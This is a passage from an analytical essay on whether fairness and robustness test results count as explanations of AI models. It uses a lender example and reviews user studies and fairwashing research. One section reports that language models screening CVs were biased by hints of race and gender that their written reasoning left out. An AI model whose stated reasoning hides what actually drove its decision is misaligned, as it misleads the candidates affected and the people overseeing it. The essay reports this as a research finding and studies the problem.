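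Researchers at the credit-reporting company Experian tried to define fairness through explanations in *Fairness by Explicability and Adversarial SHAP Learning* (Hickey, Di Stefano and Vasileiou, 2020). They imagined an outside auditor who can't see the model and so builds a simpler one that predicts its results from group membership and perhaps other information. They called the original model "explicably fair" if SHAP, applied to the auditor's model, attributes no more to group membership for one group than for the other.

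The simplest model an auditor can fit to the lender's decisions is a straight line with group membership as its only input. The slope of that line is 0.60 − 0.42 = 0.18. SHAP attributes +0.09 to membership of group 1 and −0.09 to membership of group 2, a difference equal to the 18-point gap. The explanation and the fairness test therefore give the same number, but the explanation describes the auditor's model, not the lender's, which never uses group membership. Rudin gives an example of the same fault, in which a summary attributes a prediction to race when the prediction was based on age and criminal history.

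An auditor who also knew everyone's income, debt and postcode could reach the opposite verdict. That auditor could reproduce every decision without using group membership, attribute nothing to it, and declare the lender fair. Hickey and colleagues accept that the verdict depends on the auditor's data and methods, and that passing the test does not guarantee statistical fairness.

Explanations are more useful alongside fairness tests. Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset*, studied models that predict deaths in hospital, using records of 43,005 intensive care stays. Fairness measures showed that in groups with higher death rates, the models tended to be worse at telling who would die. Feature importance showed that the models relied on race to different degrees for different groups. Both methods were needed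 to find out which groups got worse predictions and that the models used race. Neither result establishes that the reliance on race caused the differences in accuracy.

Other researchers have often claimed more than this. Luca Deck and colleagues reviewed 175 articles for a critical survey published in 2024 and found seven typical claims about how explanations benefit fairness. They judged many of the claims vague, lacking in ethical grounding or poorly matched to what the methods can do, and recommended treating explanation as one tool among many.

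### Reasons that a language model leaves out

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to explain the answer without a separate method. Hiring decisions are a good test of this reasoning because a researcher can change a detail in a CV without changing the qualifications. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks did this with several commercial and open models in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025).

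Earlier work suggested that telling a model not to discriminate was enough to prevent bias. Karvonen and Marks found that this stopped working once they added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups. Where differences appeared, they favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The models could also infer a candidate's background from hints such as a college affiliation, and the resulting bias did not appear in their written reasoning.

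Here, the fairness test explains the model's decision better than the model's own written reasoning does. If two CVs differ only in details that signal race or gender, such as the candidate's college, and the model treats them differently, those details affected the decision, even if the reasoning doesn't mention them. A candidate who read only the reasoning might learn about gaps in her experience and never suspect that her college affected the decision.

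Karvonen and Marks then identified patterns in the models' internal activity that correspond to race and gender, and neutralised them while the models were running. The differences in interview rates fell below 2.5% in every case and usually below 1%. This intervention on part of the mechanism supports a more specific explanation than the CV results could, namely that much of the gap depended on the models' internal representation of race and gender. They still needed the fairness test to find the gap and to measure how much of it remained.

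## The argument that the audience decides, and what studies of people show

By changing details in CVs, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks learned that several hiring models responded to signs of race and gender. A rejected candidate who read their interview rates still wouldn't know whether those signs had cost her an interview. Perhaps, then, whether a test result explains a model depends on who receives it and what they need to understand. This idea supports an argument for counting some test results as explanations:

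1. Something explains a model to an audience if it gives that audience the understanding of the model that it needs.
2. Some audiences need to understand how a model treats different groups, or how it responds to changes.
3. Fairness tests and robustness tests provide that understanding.
4. So for those audiences, the test results are explanations.

The conclusion covers only certain audiences. It doesn't imply that an approval ratio of 0.70 explains anything to Ana.

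### What the audience contributes

Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, come close to stating the first premise. They define explainability as a process in which people use what they already know to reason about "transparent insights" into a system and come to understand it. They use decision trees of different sizes to illustrate that transparency alone isn't enough, since someone could inspect every split in a huge tree and still not understand what it does.

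On this definition, the lender's ratio of 0.70 is an insight that may or may not lead to understanding. An auditor who knows that the model takes 10 points off for postcode B, and that most of group 2 live there, can work out a likely reason for the gap, while someone who doesn't know this learns only how large the gap is.

According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a review for the construction industry, Langer and colleagues hold in a 2021 paper that explainable AI succeeds if it satisfies what stakeholders want, and they divide each want into two parts. The substantial part is that the system has some property, such as fairness. The epistemic part is that the stakeholder knows, or can assess, whether it does. Reweighing the lender's past records might help make the system fair, while a fairness test helps the stakeholder assess whether it is.

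This supports the first premise less than it seems to. Langer and colleagues describe what explanations should achieve, but things other than explanations might achieve it too. A certificate from a trusted regulator could satisfy someone who wants to know whether the lender is fair, but it wouldn't explain the lender's model. *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) avoids this problem by treating explanation methods as means to a specific epistemic end. For counterfactuals, that end is to explain how a model's outputs depend on its inputs. So even after choosing an audience, somebody still has to specify what the explanation should explain.

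### Which results would inform whom

*Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) lists Langer and colleagues' four main groups as developers, users, deployers and affected people. The table below replaces deployers with auditors, who have the most obvious use for fairness tests. The user is a loan officer who sees the model's recommendation and makes the final decision. Suppose a test shows that the model is wrong about a third of self-employed applicants, whose incomes vary from year to year.

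| Audience | Question | A result that would help | A result that wouldn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Why do so few people in postcode B get loans? | Changing their postcode to A raises approvals from 36 to 48 | The average distance to the decision boundary is 5.19 |
| Auditor | Do the two groups get loans at the same rate? | The model approves 60 of 100 in one and 42 of 100 in the other | Ana's refusal flips at 3.5 |
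| Loan officer | When should I overrule the model? | It is wrong about a third of self-employed applicants | The approval ratio is 0.70 |
| Ana | Why did the lender refuse me? | It would have approved her in postcode A | The model is right about 85% of applicants |

The results in the last column can have other uses. An average distance of 5.19, for example, might help a developer choose between two models, but it doesn't help with the question in the table. The results that help the developer and Ana come from changing an input and rerunning the model, while those that help the auditor and the loan officer come from counting outcomes.

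People in the same role can also need different things. *Explainable AI, but explainable to whom?* (2021), a case study of a model for diagnosing COVID-19, found that needs varied between stakeholder groups and that people who worked more closely with the model seemed to need more accurate explanations. That may describe a development project well, but it would be a poor rule for a lender, because Ana is further from the model than anyone else in the table and an inaccurate explanation could deprive her of the chance to contest her refusal.

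### The questions people ask

Evidence for the second premise comes from product designers. For *Questioning the AI* (2020), Liao, Gruen and Miller (Sarah Miller, not Tim Miller) interviewed 20 design practitioners at IBM about what users of AI products want to understand. They prepared a bank of questions in nine categories, including "why", "why not" and "what if". Two categories closely match tests. "Performance" covers how accurate a model is and what mistakes it makes. "How to still be this" covers which changes to an input would leave the output the same, which a local robustness test shows.

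The question bank is weaker evidence than it looks, because Liao and colleagues derived most of its categories from what existing explanation methods could answer. They added questions about performance because they took a broad view of explainability, in which anything that makes a model more transparent counts. The bank shows that test results can answer questions about a model, but including those questions already assumes this broad view.

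The interviews give better evidence of what users ask. Only three of the 170 user questions the designers mentioned were about what would happen if the input changed, including which changes would preserve the output. The designers often ranked "why" and "why not" questions highest and repeatedly ranked performance questions last, especially for users with no background in AI. Many hesitated to show accuracy figures, because lay users find them hard to interpret and a model may do worse in practice than it did on test data. They thought users would rather know whether a model was good enough for a particular purpose, and where it would fail.

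None of the nine categories is about fairness, although users did ask about bias in the training data and whether it covered important subgroups. All of this evidence comes from designers at one company, and auditors would presumably give fairness much higher priority.

*Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021), a later guide for designers, pairs each category of question with suitable techniques. It recommends accuracy metrics and model cards for "performance", and methods such as anchors for "how to still be this". Yet it lists fairness and robustness as design issues in addition to explainability. The team tried the process with nine doctors and research nurses who might use a model that predicts patients' risks. One asked about the demographics of the training data because she wanted to know the model's limits and when she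 could rely on it. A breakdown of the model's accuracy by patient group would have addressed her concern more directly than a description of the data.

### Sensitivity, group statistics and perceived fairness

Two experiments compared explanations that resemble tests with other kinds. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, wrote fictional cases in which a computer refused someone a loan, a promotion or cheap car insurance, for example. They used four styles of explanation:

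- **Input influence** listed how strongly each input counted for or against the person.
- **Sensitivity** stated how much each input would have to differ to change the decision.
- **Case-based** described the most similar person in the training data.
- **Demographic** gave the outcomes for people of the same age, gender, income or occupation.

The sensitivity style is close to a local robustness test that varies one input at a time, and the demographic style uses figures of the same kind as approval rates.

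In interviews with 19 people, several liked the sensitivity style of explanation because it suggested what the applicant could do differently. The demographic style did worse. One participant, told that the bank had frozen the accounts of 1.5% of women, said "That gives you nothing", and another objected to "reducing a human being to a percentage".

The online experiments gave less clear results. When 325 people each saw only one style, or no explanation, the style made little difference to how just they thought the decisions were. Another 65 people saw all four styles for the same applicant, and they rated case-based explanations as less fair than sensitivity explanations. Ratings of understanding and fairness were somewhat correlated (0.40), so people who think a process is fair may be more inclined to say they understand it.

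In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) trained two versions of a model on Florida data to predict whether defendants would reoffend, one using the original data and the other using data processed to reduce racial bias. Each of 160 online workers saw one version and one of the four explanation styles, and rated the fairness of six predictions from 1 to 7. In two of the six cases, changing only the defendant's race would have changed the original model's prediction.

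The sensitivity explanations stated this explicitly, for example that a defendant would have got a different prediction if he had been white. This is a switching test for fairness, presented as an explanation. Participants generally rated such cases as less fair than the others, and the difference was significantly larger with sensitivity explanations than with input influence explanations. The demographic explanations exposed the problem less well than the sensitivity explanations, though the contrast fell just short of statistical significance. They described outcomes in the training data and were the same for every defendant with the same prediction, so they couldn't show that race had determined the prediction in a particular case.

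This is good evidence that people can learn something true about a model from a switching test. But their fairness ratings also depended on their values. The third of participants who thought it was fair to use race to predict reoffending, or who had no strong view, didn't rate the original model as less fair than the processed one. They may have understood the explanation as well as everyone else and not minded what it showed. A fairness rating is therefore a poor measure of understanding, even when it reflects a real property of the model.

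A more recent study shows that people's reactions to a test result depend on what they believe caused it. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people, most of them with some technical background, to rate hypothetical models that detect cancer in patients of two races. Participants first learned how accurate a separate model for each race would be. When the separate models were equally accurate, participants preferred a final model with equal accuracy for both races. When one was 10 points more accurate, they tended to rate as fairest a final model that kept the difference, even above one that raised accuracy for the worse-off race to the higher level.

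The amount of training data mattered too. When the race with lower accuracy also had much less data, participants showed no significant preference between the models. When that race had more data, they usually preferred to keep the gap, apparently because they took it to mean that cancer was harder to detect in those patients. So the same 10-point gap could seem acceptable or suspicious depending on its likely cause. An auditor who learns only that the lender has an 18-point gap may likewise guess at the cause.

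### Telling people where a model fails

People can also use test results to make better decisions. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested this with 225 online workers who had to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. One group worked alone, another saw an AI's answers, and a third also saw warnings about the types of items the AI did badly on. The AI was a mock-up whose accuracy the researchers controlled. It was correct on 95% of ordinary items but on only 40% and 20% of items in two weak categories.

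With the warnings, people were significantly more accurate than those working alone on the reviews (by 6 to 22 percentage points) and the birds (by up to 16 points). The difference was not significant on the satellite images, where people working alone already scored about 90%. However, people who got the warnings didn't do significantly better overall on any task than those who saw only the AI's answers. The warnings helped most clearly with two similar kinds of woodpecker, where people who saw only the AI's answers often accepted its mistakes. The warnings had no significant effect on how much people trusted the AI or how helpful they found it.

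Cabrera and colleagues don't call these warnings explanations, because they think explainable AI is about *why* a system produced an output, and the warnings describe *what* it tends to do. But they hope the warnings will improve people's mental models of the AI, which is close to what Sokol and Flach mean by understanding.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent study of fairness results as explanations. In it, 48 Americans each made parole decisions under three conditions, in varying orders: alone, with an AI's recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's racial bias. The chart showed how large the bias was, which race it favoured, and how much each feature contributed to it.

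Overall accuracy stayed at about 60% in all three conditions, but the gaps between groups shrank. For each participant, Daish and colleagues calculated the difference in accuracy between decisions about Black and white prisoners. It averaged 27 percentage points when people worked alone, 17 with recommendations and 11 with both recommendations and charts. The gaps between men and women fell by a similar amount. Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer.

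A simpler explanation is that the number of decisions per person rose from 8 alone to 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts. Suppose an unbiased participant is right 60% of the time about everyone. Judging four Black and four white prisoners alone, this person would show an average gap of about 27 points by chance. The average gap would fall to about 19 points with eight prisoners of each race and about 14 with 16 of each. The actual results follow this pattern closely. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation before the study found no significant effect from the different numbers of decisions, but this arithmetic suggests that chance could explain the whole improvement.

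Even a real improvement wouldn't show that people had understood the AI. The researchers generated the charts with random numbers, and half of the charts showed high bias. Those charts were false, because the AI's recommendations were balanced across race and sex by design and were right exactly half the time. If the false charts did make people decide more fairly, it was by misleading them about the system.

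### Wanting accuracy instead of an explanation

People may want a test result because they don't need an explanation. When the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute held citizens' juries to prepare their guidance, jurors considered explanations more important in recruitment and criminal justice than in healthcare, as the ICO's Hubbard (2019) reports in *When it comes to explaining AI decisions, context matters*. In the first two areas, jurors wanted to challenge decisions, learn from them and check that they had been treated fairly. In healthcare, they preferred to know that a decision was accurate rather than why the system had made it.

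These jurors treated accuracy and reasons as alternatives, and the natural way to describe their preference is that accuracy made an explanation less necessary. If a proven accuracy rate counted as an explanation whenever it met a patient's needs, we would have to say instead that they chose one explanation over another. The first premise avoids this result only because it requires an *understanding of the model*, which is more than reassurance about it.

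A defender of the argument can reply that knowing what a model does is a kind of understanding. Sokol and Flach describe a *functional* understanding, which is enough to use something, and a *structural* understanding of how and why it works. For a light, functional understanding is knowing that the switch turns it on, and structural understanding includes knowing about the circuit and the current. Ana can benefit from learning that a different postcode would have got her the loan, even if she doesn't understand the lender's software.

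But in this example, even functional understanding involves knowing what the switch does. Someone who knows only that the light is on 60% of evenings couldn't operate the switch. Changing postcodes and rerunning the model is like flipping the switch, but an approval rate is more like that statistic, so the reply works better for switching tests and counterfactual searches than for rates and scores.

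### If the audience decides, a misleading report could count

Suppose the lender tells Ana that it would have approved her if her income had been 7 higher, but doesn't mention her postcode. She may feel she fully understands the refusal. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) has a similar example of a bank that favours one demographic group. The bank tells an applicant that twice the income would have got them the loan, but doesn't admit that belonging to that group would have. If an explanation only has to satisfy its audience, both lenders have explained their decisions.

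Fairwashing is the use of manipulated explanations to make an unfair model look fair. *Fairwashing* (2019) introduced a program that searches for simple sets of rules that imitate a model closely but look fairer than it is. In a follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues showed that such rules can also rationalise the model's later decisions about other people, and that rules made for one model can work for another. They concluded that fairwashing will be hard to detect in practice.

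They propose measuring the risk by calculating how fair or unfair a close imitation could look. Suppose an auditor accepts any simple model that agrees with the lender's on at least 95% of its 200 decisions. The simple model can differ on up to ten decisions, each of which changes the approval gap by 1 point. The real gap is 18 points, but an acceptable imitation could in principle show anything from 8 to 28.

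Tests can be just as misleading if the lender chooses which ones to report. The lender could truthfully publish only the approval rates within each postcode, which are almost equal, or report that switching an applicant's group never changes a decision. An auditor who saw only those results might conclude that the lender had no disparity to explain.

The best reply is to require that the understanding be accurate. An audience can decide which question it needs answered, but not whether the answer is correct. Even a true explanation can leave someone with a mistaken understanding of the model. If Ana hears only about her income, she will probably expect the lender to refuse a colleague in postcode A with the same salary and debt, and she will be wrong.

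### Reading the numbers

People also need some expertise to use test results. In Cabrera and colleagues' fake-review task, the AI was right about only 20% of the reviews in one weak category. Since each review was either real or fake, anyone who knew this could have scored 80% on those reviews by always choosing the opposite of the AI's answer. Yet people who got the warnings did no better on those reviews than people who didn't. Cabrera and colleagues think the warnings may not have been actionable enough in this task, but a more useful statistic would be hard to design.

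Other researchers have guarded against the same problem. Daish and colleagues found in a pilot that people understood the size and direction of the bias in their charts but struggled with its practical consequences, so they added an introductory video. Tong and colleagues avoided showing how common cancer was in each group because they expected even their participants, who had some knowledge of machine learning, to misread it.

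This limits the argument but doesn't refute it, because if explanation depends on the audience, a robustness score can explain something to an engineer even if it explains nothing to Ana. The same is true of SHAP, which few applicants could interpret without help. It is a bigger problem for supporters who want a lender to satisfy everyone by publishing its test results.

### Whether the studies measured understanding

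Researchers can measure an accurate understanding, for instance by asking people to predict a model's output, as Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed. Sokol and Flach also argue for judging explanations by how much understanding the audience gains. The user studies mostly measured something else:

| Study | People | Perceived fairness | Trust | Understanding | Decision quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
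| Binns and colleagues | 19, 325 and 65 | Yes | No | Self-rated only | No |
| Dodge and colleagues | 160 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cabrera and colleagues | 225 | No | Yes | An open question | Yes |
| Daish and colleagues | 48 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Tong and colleagues | 85 | Yes | No | No | No |

Binns and colleagues said they weren't concerned with how faithfully an explanation conveyed the model's logic, and since they had invented the decisions, there was no real model to understand. Dodge and colleagues asked people to identify a feature that the software didn't use, but only as an attention check. Cabrera and colleagues asked people to describe any patterns they noticed in the AI's behaviour. More people mentioned the AI's failures after seeing the warnings, but the answers were inconsistent and showed few clear differences.

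A prediction test would be easy to run on the lender's model. Someone who knows only that it approves 51% of applicants can do no better than guess "approved" every time, which would be correct for 51% of the 200 applicants. Someone who also knows each group's approval rate and each applicant's group can guess "approved" for group 1 and "refused" for group 2. Those guesses would be correct for 60 applicants in group 1 and 58 in group 2, or 59% overall. Someone who knows the formula would get 100% right.

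By this measure, the fairness result adds very little. But an auditor may only want to predict how many people in each group will get loans, and the approval rates are excellent for that as long as future applicants resemble past ones.
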